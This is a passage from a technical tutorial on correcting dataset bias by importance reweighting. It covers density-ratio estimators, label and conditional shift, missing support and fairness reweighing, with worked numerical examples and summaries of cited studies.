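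Their own method, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits a function u(x) that can be evaluated anywhere. The function is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on up to 100 reference examples, each with a coefficient of zero or more. KLIEP looks for the u that makes u(x) × p_bias(x) as close as possible to p_ref(x). It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average over p_ref of log[p_ref(x) / (u(x) × p_bias(x))]. Only the part with log u(x) depends on u, so the task becomes

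maximise (1/m) Σ log u(z_j), subject to (1/n) Σ u(x_i) = 1

Without the constraint, the method could raise every weight indefinitely. With it, a larger weight in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere.

KLIEP's kernel width can be chosen by cross-validation on the z_j. Sugiyama and colleagues count this as an advantage because they had in mind a setting where the z_j are plentiful and the training examples are few. A fair reference set is usually smaller than the training set, so cross-validation splits the scarcer sample.

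A test of KLIEP used two bell-shaped distributions whose centres were one standard deviation apart, with 100 training examples, 1,000 reference examples and between 1 and 20 dimensions. The error from estimating the two densities separately and dividing them rose sharply with the number of dimensions. KLIEP did much better, and with kernel widths chosen by cross-validation it also beat logistic regression, a simple classifier. This result is only weak evidence about classifiers in general, because the test used a kernel version of logistic regression. Plain logistic regression would have suited these distributions, since it fits log w(x) as a linear function of x, which is its true form here.

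Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the average squared error of the weights over the training distribution. The true weights are unknown, but expanding the square removes the problem:

½ E_bias[(u − w)²] = ½ E_bias[u²] − E_bias[w × u] + constant = ½ E_bias[u²] − E_ref[u] + constant

The second step is the identity from the previous section with u in place of the loss. Both remaining averages can be estimated from the samples. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, allows negative coefficients and then sets any negative weights to zero, as *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) describes. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) showed that the solution and the cross-validation score then both have closed formulas, which makes the method fast. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*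 (2025) chose uLSIF to weight records from private agencies for Japanese labour statistics. One reason it gave against kernel mean matching was that the method has no way to set the kernel width.

If gender is the only feature, all three methods give the same weights as before, 5 and 0.556. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori developed a framework that includes them and logistic regression as special cases. The methods differ in how they penalise errors and, in practice, in the functions they can fit. Enabe and Provasi, who used KLIEP and both least-squares methods as baselines in 2026, note that these methods usually fix their kernels in advance instead of learning features from the data. This is tolerable for a table with a few columns, but a neural classifier is the more natural choice for photographs, because pixel similarity is a poor guide to whether two faces are alike.

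### When the two sets are too easy to tell apart

In the earlier example, the training faces come from film premieres and the reference faces from passport booths, so a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly by the background. Nearly every training face then gets a probability, and so a weight, close to zero, while a few actors photographed against plain walls get enormous weights. This is partly correct, because premiere photographs are rare among passport photographs, but the estimates are also likely to be badly wrong.

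A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, a failure that *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) named the density chasm. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9999 to 0.999999 lowers the loss by only about 0.0001, but multiplies the odds, and so the estimated ratio, by 100. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows the same effect in a one-parameter example, where the loss becomes flatter around its minimum as the two distributions move apart. Chance variation in the sample then determines the fitted value.

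Rhodes and colleagues found that the failure typically sets in when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeds about 20 nats. This divergence is the average of log w(x) over the reference distribution, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At 20 nats, a typical reference example is about 485 million times as probable under p_ref as under p_bias. In the face example, the divergence is only 0.51 nats. The threshold is rough, since their own demonstration fails at about 13 nats. That demonstration compares a bell curve whose standard deviation is one millionth with one whose standard deviation is 1. The model has the right form and only one parameter to fit, yet the estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples. Over the range they tested, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall steadily.

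Their remedy is to build a bridge of intermediate datasets. They pair examples from the two sets at random and mix each pair in gradually changing proportions, so that each dataset differs only slightly from the next. A separate ratio estimate compares each neighbouring pair, and the product of the estimates gives the full ratio:

p_0(x) / p_m(x) = [p_0(x) / p_1(x)] × [p_1(x) / p_2(x)] × … × [p_{m−1}(x) / p_m(x)]

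A ratio of one million can be the product of six ratios of 10, and odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 0.91, which is well below 1. In the bell-curve demonstration, the bridge did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

Each link in the bridge is trained only on two neighbouring datasets, but the user needs its value for examples from the two ends. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and reported that it caused no trouble in their experiments. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, found a simple case where it did. With two narrow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, all four links were accurate on their own training data, but they and their product were wrong on examples from the ends. Srivastava and colleagues instead trained one classifier to distinguish all the datasets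 at once, including the intermediate ones, so that training covered every region, and got better estimates in their tests.

According to *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), the chained method still fails to learn the distribution of images more complicated than MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) replaced the chain with a continuous path and estimated how fast the log density changes along it. Adding up those changes requires many evaluations of the network, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) proposes an approximation that needs only one step.

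A bridge helps reweighting less than these results suggest, because it improves the estimate of the weights but not the overlap between the two distributions. The mean squared weight E_bias[w²] equals E_ref[w], and an average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm, so the mean squared weight is at least e raised to the KL divergence. At 20 nats, 10,000 biased images would be worth less than one reference image, even with exact weights. Keeping an effective sample size of 100 out of 10,000 requires a divergence below about 4.6 nats, well below the level of a density chasm. Rhodes and colleagues applied their bridge mainly to problems where the ratio itself is the goal, such as measuring how strongly two variables depend on each other.

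The problem grows quickly for text and other sequences, because the ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the steps are independent, the mean squared weight for the sequence is also the product of the values for its steps. A mean squared weight of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps. Where support is missing, there is no ratio to estimate, so a bridge cannot help.

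A more promising response to the passport problem is to train the classifier on features that leave out the background. The features help only if they discard information. Kimura and Hino describe a method that uses a reversible model to map both sets into a common feature space, and they say that this brings the distributions closer. Srivastava and colleagues object that a reversible map leaves the ratio unchanged and so cannot reduce the discrepancy. The method also did not work well in their tests. They are right about the KL divergence, which a reversible map leaves the same. Discarding the background reduces the divergence, but the weights then correct only the differences that the remaining features record.

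### How much the choice of estimator matters

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) tests whether different estimators lead to the same conclusions. It uses density ratios to measure fairness, not to weight training data. One of its measures, independence, compares the distributions of a model's predictions in two groups by averaging the ratio of their densities, so a value of 1 means that the groups receive the same predictions. The other two are separation, which compares predictions among people with the same actual outcome, and sufficiency, which compares outcomes among people with the same prediction.

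Twenty-two regression models were trained on each of three datasets, which cover law students' grades (about 20,000 records), crime rates in communities (2,000) and medical insurance costs (1,300). Each ratio estimator was then used to rank the 22 models by fairness, and agreement between the rankings was measured by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

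| Estimators compared | Measure | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and its lasso variant | Independence | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression and a Gaussian-kernel classifier | Independence | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Logistic regression and LSIF | Independence | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression and LSIF | Sufficiency | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.12 |

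Results from classifiers similar to logistic regression agreed almost perfectly with those from logistic regression, which is unsurprising when the classifiers have only one or two inputs. Results from other types of estimator often did not agree, and a model that looked fairer by one method sometimes looked less fair by another.

Extreme probabilities explain part of this. For one model on the crime data, logistic regression gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999, and the independence score was 79.78. Capping the probabilities works like clipping the weights, and for this model the level of the cap determined whether it was judged fair. The score fell to 46.17 with a cap of 0.999, to 8.19 with a cap of 0.99, and to 0.94 with a cap of 0.9, which is close to perfect fairness.

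A test of the explanation used 40 datasets with known true scores, generated from pairs of bell curves whose centres were between 0 and 3.9 standard deviations apart. When the centres were less than one standard deviation apart, the five classifiers' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the true scores. At three or more, the average was 0.66. Logistic regression stayed at 0.96, while a classifier with a polynomial kernel fell to −0.21. The test favours logistic regression, because the ratio of two bell curves of equal width has the form it can fit.

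Capping the probabilities at 0.99 raised the agreement between the two kernel classifiers from −0.35 to 0.95 on the most widely separated datasets. On the real data, the cap had mixed effects. For these two classifiers, it lowered the agreement on the law-student data from 0.10 to −0.21 and did not change it on the other two datasets, so extreme probabilities cannot be the only cause of the disagreement. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because a cap can make two wrong estimators agree by cutting off the same values.

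These results don't show how much a model trained with the weights would change. But they come from problems with one or two inputs, where estimating a ratio should be easy, and a few extreme ratios can distort a weighted training loss as much as an average fairness score. Estimating the weights with two different kinds of method before training takes little extra work, and if the two methods give the largest weights to different examples, at least one set of weights is wrong.

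## Which kinds of bias can reweighting remove?

Even exact weights cannot add examples that the training set lacks or change what an example contains. Reweighting therefore removes a bias only under four conditions:

1. The training distribution gives positive probability to everything that can occur in the target. A collection of faces from a source with no men breaks this condition.
2. The weights take into account every variable that affected both selection into the training set and the outcome. Suppose that 20% of people smoke at every age, that smokers are half as likely as others to volunteer for a health study, and that the study weights its volunteers by age alone. Only 11% of the weighted volunteers smoke, the same as before weighting. If 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a lung disease, the study finds a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 8%.
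3. Whatever relation the weights leave alone is the same in both sets. Spammers who start to imitate invoices break this condition for an email filter.
4. The labels are right. If managers turned down half of the suitable women who applied for a job, giving women more weight makes each wrong decision count more.

The second and third conditions are closely connected. Suppose the training set is a selection from the target population, and an example's chance of selection depends only on x. By Bayes' rule,

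p(y | x, selected) = P(selected | x, y) × p(y | x) / P(selected | x) = p(y | x)

because the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel. Covariate shift is then a consequence of how people or images entered the set. In the health study, x contains only age, while smoking affects both selection and disease, so the probabilities don't cancel. A variable that affected selection but has no connection with y once x is known does no harm. Weighting on smoking would solve the problem, but only if the reference set records it.

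### The correct weight for each kind of shift

If the two sets share a support, the ratio of the joint densities is always a correct weight. It can be split in two ways:

w(x, y) = p_ref(x, y) / p_bias(x, y)

= [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] × [p_ref(y | x) / p_bias(y | x)]

= [p_ref(y) / p_bias(y)] × [p_ref(x | y) / p_bias(x | y)]

Under covariate shift, the last factor in the second line is 1, so the weight depends on the input alone. Under label shift, the last factor in the third line is 1, so the weight depends on the outcome alone. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) treats both as special cases of a model in which the weight is a function of the input times a function of the outcome. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers another mixed case, in which the outcome's frequency changes differently across groups z, as in an influenza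 epidemic that mainly affects children.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Correct weight | What the reference set must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(y \| x) | p_ref(x) / p_bias(x) | Inputs |
| Label shift | p(x \| y) | p_ref(y) / p_bias(y) | How common each outcome is |
| Label shift within groups | p(x \| y, z) | p_ref(y, z) / p_bias(y, z) | How common each outcome is in each group |
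| Conditional shift in general | Nothing in particular | p_ref(x, y) / p_bias(x, y) | Inputs together with their outcomes |

Using the wrong row can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a doctor has 10,000 patient records from ordinary months, and 10% of the patients had influenza. Fever occurs in 80% of influenza patients and 10% of the others, so 17% of all patients had a fever (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). In an epidemic month, 30% of patients have influenza and the fever rate within each group is unchanged, so 31% have a fever (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). This is label shift, and the correct weights are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for influenza patients and 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for the others. A user who assumed covariate shift would instead weight by fever, giving feverish patients a weight of 0.31/0.17 = 1.82 and the others 0.69/0.83 = 0.83.

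| Patients | Training records | Weighted by outcome (correct) | Weighted by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, fever | 800 | 2,400 | 1,459 |
| Influenza, no fever | 200 | 600 | 166 |
| No influenza, fever | 900 | 700 | 1,641 |
| No influenza, no fever | 8,100 | 6,300 | 6,734 |
| Share of feverish patients with influenza | 47% | 77% | 47% |

Both weighted sets contain 3,100 feverish patients, which exactly matches the share in the epidemic month. Both would therefore pass a check that compares their inputs with those of the reference set, although one of them implies that only 16% of patients have influenza.

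### Label-shift weights from an unlabelled reference set

The doctor may know the symptoms of the epidemic patients but not which of them have influenza. Under label shift, a classifier's errors are enough to work out the weights:

1. Train a classifier on part of the training set. Here it can be the simple rule that a patient with a fever has influenza.
2. On the rest of the training set, measure how often it predicts each outcome for each true outcome. This table is the classifier's confusion matrix. The rule predicts influenza for 80% of influenza patients and 10% of the others.
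3. Apply the classifier to the reference set and count its predictions. It predicts influenza for 31% of patients.
4. Find the share q of influenza patients that would produce this count. The equation 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31 gives q = 0.3.
5. Divide the new shares by the old ones, which gives the weights of 3 and 0.778.

The method works because the predictions depend only on x. If p(x | y) is the same in both sets, the classifier has the same error rates for each y in both, and only the proportion of patients with each y differs.

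With more than two outcomes, let C_ij be the share of held-out training examples that have prediction i and true outcome j, and let μ_i be the share of reference examples with prediction i. Then

μ_i = Σ_j P(prediction i | outcome j) × p_ref(j) = Σ_j C_ij × w_j

The second step holds because C_ij equals P(prediction i | outcome j) × p_bias(j), and multiplying by w_j replaces p_bias(j) with p_ref(j). In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ.

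The classifier can be inaccurate and badly calibrated, but its predictions have to differ between outcomes. In the example, the last step in solving for q divides by 0.7, the gap between 80% and 10%. If the classifier predicted influenza for 30% of influenza patients and 20% of the others, the gap would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the count would move the estimate of q by ten points. If the gap were zero, the matrix would have no inverse and the method could not estimate q.

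The method also depends entirely on the label shift assumption. Suppose the epidemic strain is milder and causes fever in only 60% of patients. The classifier then predicts influenza for 25% of patients, and the equation gives q = 21% instead of 30%, with no sign of a problem. Occasionally the mistake is detectable because the answer is impossible. For example, if 90% of the reference patients had a fever, q would be 114%.

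A few labels help more here than any amount of unlabelled data. If the doctor tested 40 feverish patients from the epidemic month, about 31 would have influenza under label shift and about 19 under covariate shift, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure.

### Changed relations and prejudiced labels

Weights on inputs alone cannot repair conditional shift, whatever their values. Weighting multiplies the density of each pair (x, y), so the weighted training set follows

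w(x) × p_bias(x) × p_bias(y | x) = p_ref(x) × p_bias(y | x)

The inputs now have the reference distribution, but the relation between input and outcome is still the one in the biased set.

Suppose an email filter's training set has 1,000 messages that look like invoices, 10 of them fraudulent, while 80% of such messages in current mail are fraudulent. Weights based only on appearance are the same for all 1,000 messages, so the fraudulent share stays at 1%. Weights that also depend on the label can correct this by giving each fraudulent message a weight of 80 and each genuine one 0.2. But finding those weights requires labelled current mail, and the ten fraudulent messages would make up 80% of the total weight. This would reduce the effective sample size of the 1,000 messages to about 16, so the user might do better to train on the labelled current mail directly.

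Reweighting to balance the numbers of men and women does not correct prejudiced labels. Suppose 1,000 men and 200 women with identical qualifications applied for jobs, and managers marked all the men but only half the women as suitable. Giving each woman a weight of 5 makes the weighted numbers of men and women equal, but the 100 women marked unsuitable now count as 500, as do the 100 marked suitable. A model trained on the weighted set still learns that a qualified woman has a 50% chance of being suitable.

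Weights that depend on both inputs and labels can also correct for this prejudice if somebody has relabelled a reference set fairly. Among qualified women, those marked suitable get twice the weight, and those marked unsuitable get zero. If the managers had rejected every qualified woman, there would be no correctly labelled examples of qualified women to give more weight to. If the same managers labelled the reference set, p_ref contains their prejudice, and matching it preserves that prejudice. Even correct labels and matched proportions do not guarantee equal error rates across groups.

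Inputs sometimes change meaning because of how a system records them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. The paper estimates how well the model performs on recent users, whose outcomes are not yet known, using data from older, labelled users. One method is to weight the older users to resemble the recent ones. Another is optimal transport, which here pairs each recent record with an older one and uses the older record's outcome, assuming that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not.

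The simulations covered two causes of a fall in recorded activity. In one, more users really were inactive. In the other, a database fault set activity to zero for a random half of the users. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Weighting on inputs | Optimal transport |
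|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Weighting worked almost perfectly when the population had changed, but after the database fault it was worse than doing nothing. In the older data, users with zero activity had stopped listening and were likely to cancel. After the fault, many users recorded as inactive were still listening, but weighting treated them as likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues measured the error in a performance score, not in a newly trained model, but a weighted training loss averages over the same misleading records. Recorded activity fell in both cases, so the inputs alone can't justify the covariate-shift assumption.

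### When weighting is needless

Under covariate shift, a predictive model may not need weights. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between x and y, then ordinary maximum-likelihood training is consistent. That is, the model's predictions approach the true relation as the data grow, even though the inputs have the wrong distribution. Sugiyama and colleagues credit this result to Shimodaira.

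For example, suppose the true relation is y = x², and x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. These values have shares of 45%, 45% and 10% in the training set, and 10%, 45% and 45% in the reference set. A straight line can't pass through all three points, so the weights determine which points it fits more closely. The unweighted line predicts 3.05 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. The weighted line predicts 3.79 there, but its error at x = 0 grows from 0.21 to 0.95. A quadratic curve passes through all three points with or without weights.

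Sugiyama and colleagues argue that users cannot simply choose a flexible enough model, because a model that is too flexible for the amount of data has very high variance. Users still have to choose a level of flexibility, and cross-validation, the usual tool for this choice, itself needs the weights under covariate shift. This argument is sound for models of moderate size. In networks that fit every training example, weights can lose much of their effect for a different reason.

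*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) made the result more precise for kernel methods, which predict an outcome from the outcomes of similar examples. If the method can represent the true function and the weights have an upper limit, unweighted fitting achieves the best possible learning rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Weighting therefore can't improve the rate much, though the shift still raises the error bound, which grows with the largest weight.

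Unweighted fitting becomes suboptimal when the weights have no upper limit and only their mean square is finite. Using weights clipped at a suitable threshold restores a near-optimal rate. A rough explanation is that kernel methods penalise complicated functions, and this penalty outweighs the training examples where they are very scarce. Larger weights give those examples more influence on the fit.

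Feng and colleagues illustrate this case with training inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 0.4, and target inputs from one centred on 1.5 with a variance of 0.6. The mean squared weight is finite but about 89,000. At that size, 10,000 training examples with exact weights would be worth less than one target example, so the weights need clipping.

A user who faces label shift still has to correct for it, because label shift also changes p(y | x). In the influenza example, a model that fits the unweighted records perfectly gives a feverish patient a 47% chance of influenza, but the correct figure during the epidemic is 77%.

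Making a generator more flexible only makes it reproduce the skew in its training set more faithfully, because its output is the distribution itself. A perfect generator trained on the unweighted CelebA faces produces 90% women. However, a generator without captions has no outcome y, so if the weights depend on the whole image, no relation between image and outcome has to stay the same across the two sets, and reweighting requires only that they share support.

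In an image generator that works from captions, the captions are inputs and the images are outcomes. Weights that depend only on captions can make the word "doctor" more common in training, but they don't change the share of women among the pictures of doctors.

### When the training set misses part of the target

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four ways the supports of a training and a target distribution can be related. UK Biobank, which recruited people aged 40 to 69, can illustrate all four if age is the only variable that matters.

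| Relation of the supports | Example of a target | Does weighting give the correct average loss? |
|---|---|---|
| They match | People aged 40 to 69 | Yes |
| The training support is wider | People aged 50 to 59 | Yes, and everyone else gets a weight of zero |
| The target support is wider | All adults | No |
| They partly overlap | People aged 18 to 64 | No |

When part of the target distribution lies outside the training support, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every model. Fang and colleagues prove this by splitting the true loss into the part from inside the training support, which the weighted loss reproduces, and the part from outside, which it omits. The omitted part is positive as long as every example has a positive loss.

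Training on a loss that is too low can still produce a good model. In a test with artificial data, Fang and colleagues placed two classes, red and blue, in four squares arranged two by two. The 200 training points came only from the two squares on the left, with red at the top and blue at the bottom, while the target covered all four. In one version, the squares on the right had the same colours as the squares beside them, and a classifier trained with weights extended the boundary to the right and did very well. In the other version, the colours on the right were reversed. The weighted classifier drew the same boundary and misclassified the squares on the right, so its accuracy was 50%. The exact weights were the same for every training point in both versions, so weighting contributed nothing to the success in the first. The classifier succeeded there because the missing squares happened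 to resemble the ones beside them.

Their remedy, generalised importance weighting, uses the reference examples themselves where the training set has none. It needs a reference set with labels. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the outline of a dataset, marks each reference example as inside or outside the region that the training data cover. If α is the share inside, training minimises

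α × E_bias[w × loss] + (1 − α) × E_ref[loss | outside]

The weights w in this formula must be estimated from only the inside part of the reference set, so that they average 1. The ordinary ratio p_ref / p_bias averages only α here, so multiplying it by α again would give the inside part too little weight. Fang and colleagues' implementation correctly estimates the weights from the inside examples.

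Suppose all 10,000 training faces are women and half of the 1,000 reference faces are men. Then α is 0.5, every woman in the training set gets a weight of 1, and the 500 reference men supply the other half of the objective. Each of them counts as much as 20 women from the training set. The method therefore adds the missing men, but the model still has only those 500 photographs from which to learn what men look like.

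In the test with reversed colours, the method did well with only four labelled reference points, one in each square. Fang and colleagues report that it outperformed ordinary weighting on benchmark datasets when the training set lacked part of the target. The hardest step in practice is deciding which reference examples lie outside the training set's support. Fang and colleagues warn that standard tests for a difference between two datasets don't show whether the supports differ, because these tests respond to any shift.

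The average weight is a partial check for missing coverage. With exact weights, it equals the share of the reference distribution that the training support covers, which is 0.5 for the all-female training set. But an average well below 1 can also come from poorly estimated weights, and the average can't be used to detect missing coverage with methods such as KLIEP, which force it to be 1.

### How common is conditional shift in real data?

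Much of the theory of reweighting assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. In tables of real records, that relation often changes too. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets with natural shifts and found that this change, called conditional shift, was the most common kind. It also tested methods that train a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training one, and they performed no better than ordinary training.

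Zeng, Liu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), using 7,650 pairs in three tabular datasets. They say that shifts in the inputs are more dominant in images than in tables. An image usually contains everything needed to predict its label, while a table often lacks variables that matter. If one of these missing variables has a different distribution in two places, the relation between the recorded variables and the outcome also differs. Face photographs are therefore a relatively easy case for reweighting, and success with them is weak evidence that it will work on medical or financial records.

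In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) tested the covariate-shift assumption under conditions that should have suited it. They used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments as exactly as possible. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the result at the other, after adjusting for recorded differences between the participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. One of their two adjustment methods, entropy balancing, chooses weights that make the averages of these variables match across the two sites. The other combines weights with a model of the outcome.

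Each prediction came with an interval that should contain the other site's result 95% of the time if covariate shift holds. The actual rate was below 95% in both projects. For some hypotheses it was lower than the rate for intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding from welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in recorded variables explained less than 10% of the disagreement between sites.

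An earlier multi-site study found that such adjustments were unbiased on average. Jin and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their result, because errors in opposite directions can be large at each site and still cancel in the average. Someone who reweights one dataset for one target could therefore still get a large error.

More surprisingly, they found that the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift when they measured each in units of its own typical variation. This is compatible with the finding that weighting explained so little, because a shift that is smaller in these units can still change the result more. Suppose the recorded variables shift by 0.3 standard deviations, and the part of the result that they predict has a standard deviation of 0.2. Correcting this shift moves the estimate by 0.06. If the unexplained part shifts by 0.2 standard deviations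 and has a standard deviation of 1.5, it moves the result by 0.3.

Jin and colleagues use this pattern to make wider, more realistic intervals. They assume that the conditional shift, which a user can't measure without outcomes from the target, is at most as large as the covariate shift, which the user can measure. The interval extends on each side of the weighted estimate by the typical standardised difference in the recorded variables times the standard deviation of the unexplained part. With a difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it extends by 0.45 on each side. These intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible shift.

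The rule has empirical support mainly where differences between sites arise from many small accidents. It also held, with wider intervals than necessary, in a dataset of 13 groups of participants whom researchers had deliberately chosen to be different. But it fails if someone has deliberately matched the recorded variables. For example, two samples with identical quotas for age and gender show no covariate shift in those variables, but they could still differ by any amount in everything else.

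## Does matching a fair distribution make a classifier treat groups equally?

Matching a fair distribution does not by itself make a classifier treat groups equally. The classifier's error rate for each group also depends on how much the inputs reveal about that group, and its rate of positive predictions depends on how common the outcome is among the people it is used on.

"Equally" also has more than one meaning. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false negative rates (the share of positive cases that the classifier misses) and equal false positive rates (the share of negative cases that it marks as positive).

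These two requirements conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose group A has 20 members, 5 of them positive, and group B has 80 members, 40 of them positive. A perfect classifier makes no errors in either group, but it gives a positive prediction to 25% of A and 50% of B. To reach 45% in both groups with the same total number of positive predictions, it would have to mark four negative members of A as positive and four positive members of B as negative. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proves a formula for perfect classifiers which shows that these eight errors are the minimum.

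### Matching an imagined reference distribution

Kamiran and Calders also described a widely used way of applying weights to this problem, which they called reweighing. It needs no reference set. The user imagines a reference distribution in which group and outcome are independent, while the group sizes and the overall share of positives stay as they are in the training set. The weight is then

w(group, outcome) = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

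This is the usual density ratio, with the imagined distribution in the numerator. For the 100 people above, of whom 45 are positive, it gives these weights:

| | People | Share if group and outcome were independent | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 5 | 0.20 × 0.45 = 9% | 1.8 | 9 |
| A, negative | 15 | 0.20 × 0.55 = 11% | 0.73 | 11 |
| B, positive | 40 | 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% | 0.9 | 36 |
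| B, negative | 40 | 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% | 1.1 | 44 |

After weighting, 45% of each group is positive. This equalises the training data, but not necessarily the classifier's predictions. The documentation of AIF360, a software toolkit of fairness methods, describes the purpose of reweighing as ensuring "fairness before classification".

In the terms of the previous section, reweighing assumes label shift within groups, so it leaves the distribution of inputs among A's positive members unchanged. The weights can therefore change error rates only if training with them produces a different classifier. A finished classifier that misses 20% of A's positive cases still misses 20% of them when each case counts 1.8 times. If the inputs are less informative about A than about B, perhaps because a questionnaire covers mainly symptoms typical of B, weighting by group and outcome can't supply the missing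 information.

If a model knows each person's group and estimates probabilities correctly, the weights multiply the odds of a positive outcome by 1.8/0.733 = 2.45 in group A and by 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 in group B. This raises a probability of 35% in A to 57% and lowers a probability of 52% in B to 47%. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the decisions are the same as those of the unweighted model with a cut-off of 29% for A and 55% for B.

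Reweighting need not produce demographic parity. If the inputs fully reveal the outcome, every probability is 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds changes nothing and the gap between the groups stays at 25 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on US census records, in which men were 19 points more likely than women to have a high income. A decision tree trained without correction predicted a high income 16.5 points more often for men than for women. A variant that duplicates or drops borderline examples instead of weighting them reduced this gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing also kept accuracy high, but its trade-off between accuracy and parity was generally worse than the variant's.

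### Who bears the cost when the difference is real

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, used simulated data to find out which group is made worse off by the greater parity. They made every label correct, so any difference in prevalence between the groups was real. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The outcome depended on three inputs unrelated to group and, in some conditions, on group membership itself. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the people. Given the same inputs, the odds of a positive outcome for members of A were half, equal to, or twice those for members of B. This gave six conditions, with a prevalence of about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in A and always 10% in B.

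They repeated the simulation 3,000 times. Each time they trained six classifiers with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. All the models received group membership as an input and used a cut-off of 50%.

Reweighing made little difference when the groups had equal prevalence. When prevalence differed, it roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. It also brought the false negative rates closer together, but partly by raising the rate in the higher-prevalence group. The table shows that rise for logistic regression.

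| Group with the higher prevalence | Prevalence there and in the other group | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half (group A) | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half (group B) | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while the majority's fell from about 41% to 39%. The gap shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, and about three quarters of the reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition, so a user who looked only at accuracy and parity would have seen an improvement with no apparent downside.

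Reweighing hurts the minority most because it moves both groups' prevalences towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's. In the first row, where the overall prevalence is 10.7%, the weights act like raising the minority's cut-off from 50% to 57% and lowering the majority's only to 48%, for a correctly specified logistic regression.

Accuracy barely changed because reweighing moved errors from one group to the other and left their total nearly the same. Among 10,000 people in the first row, the minority has about 270 cases and the majority 800, so the changes in the rates amount to about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. When the minority had the lower prevalence, there were about 16 fewer missed cases in the minority and 16 more in the majority.

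Whether this counts as harm depends on the goal. Before weighting, the model missed the majority's cases more often, so a user who wants equal false negative rates might accept the exchange. A user who wants to find more of the majority's cases without missing more of the minority's should not accept it. Lowering only the majority's cut-off would achieve that second goal but cause more false alarms. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs as an alternative but did not test them.

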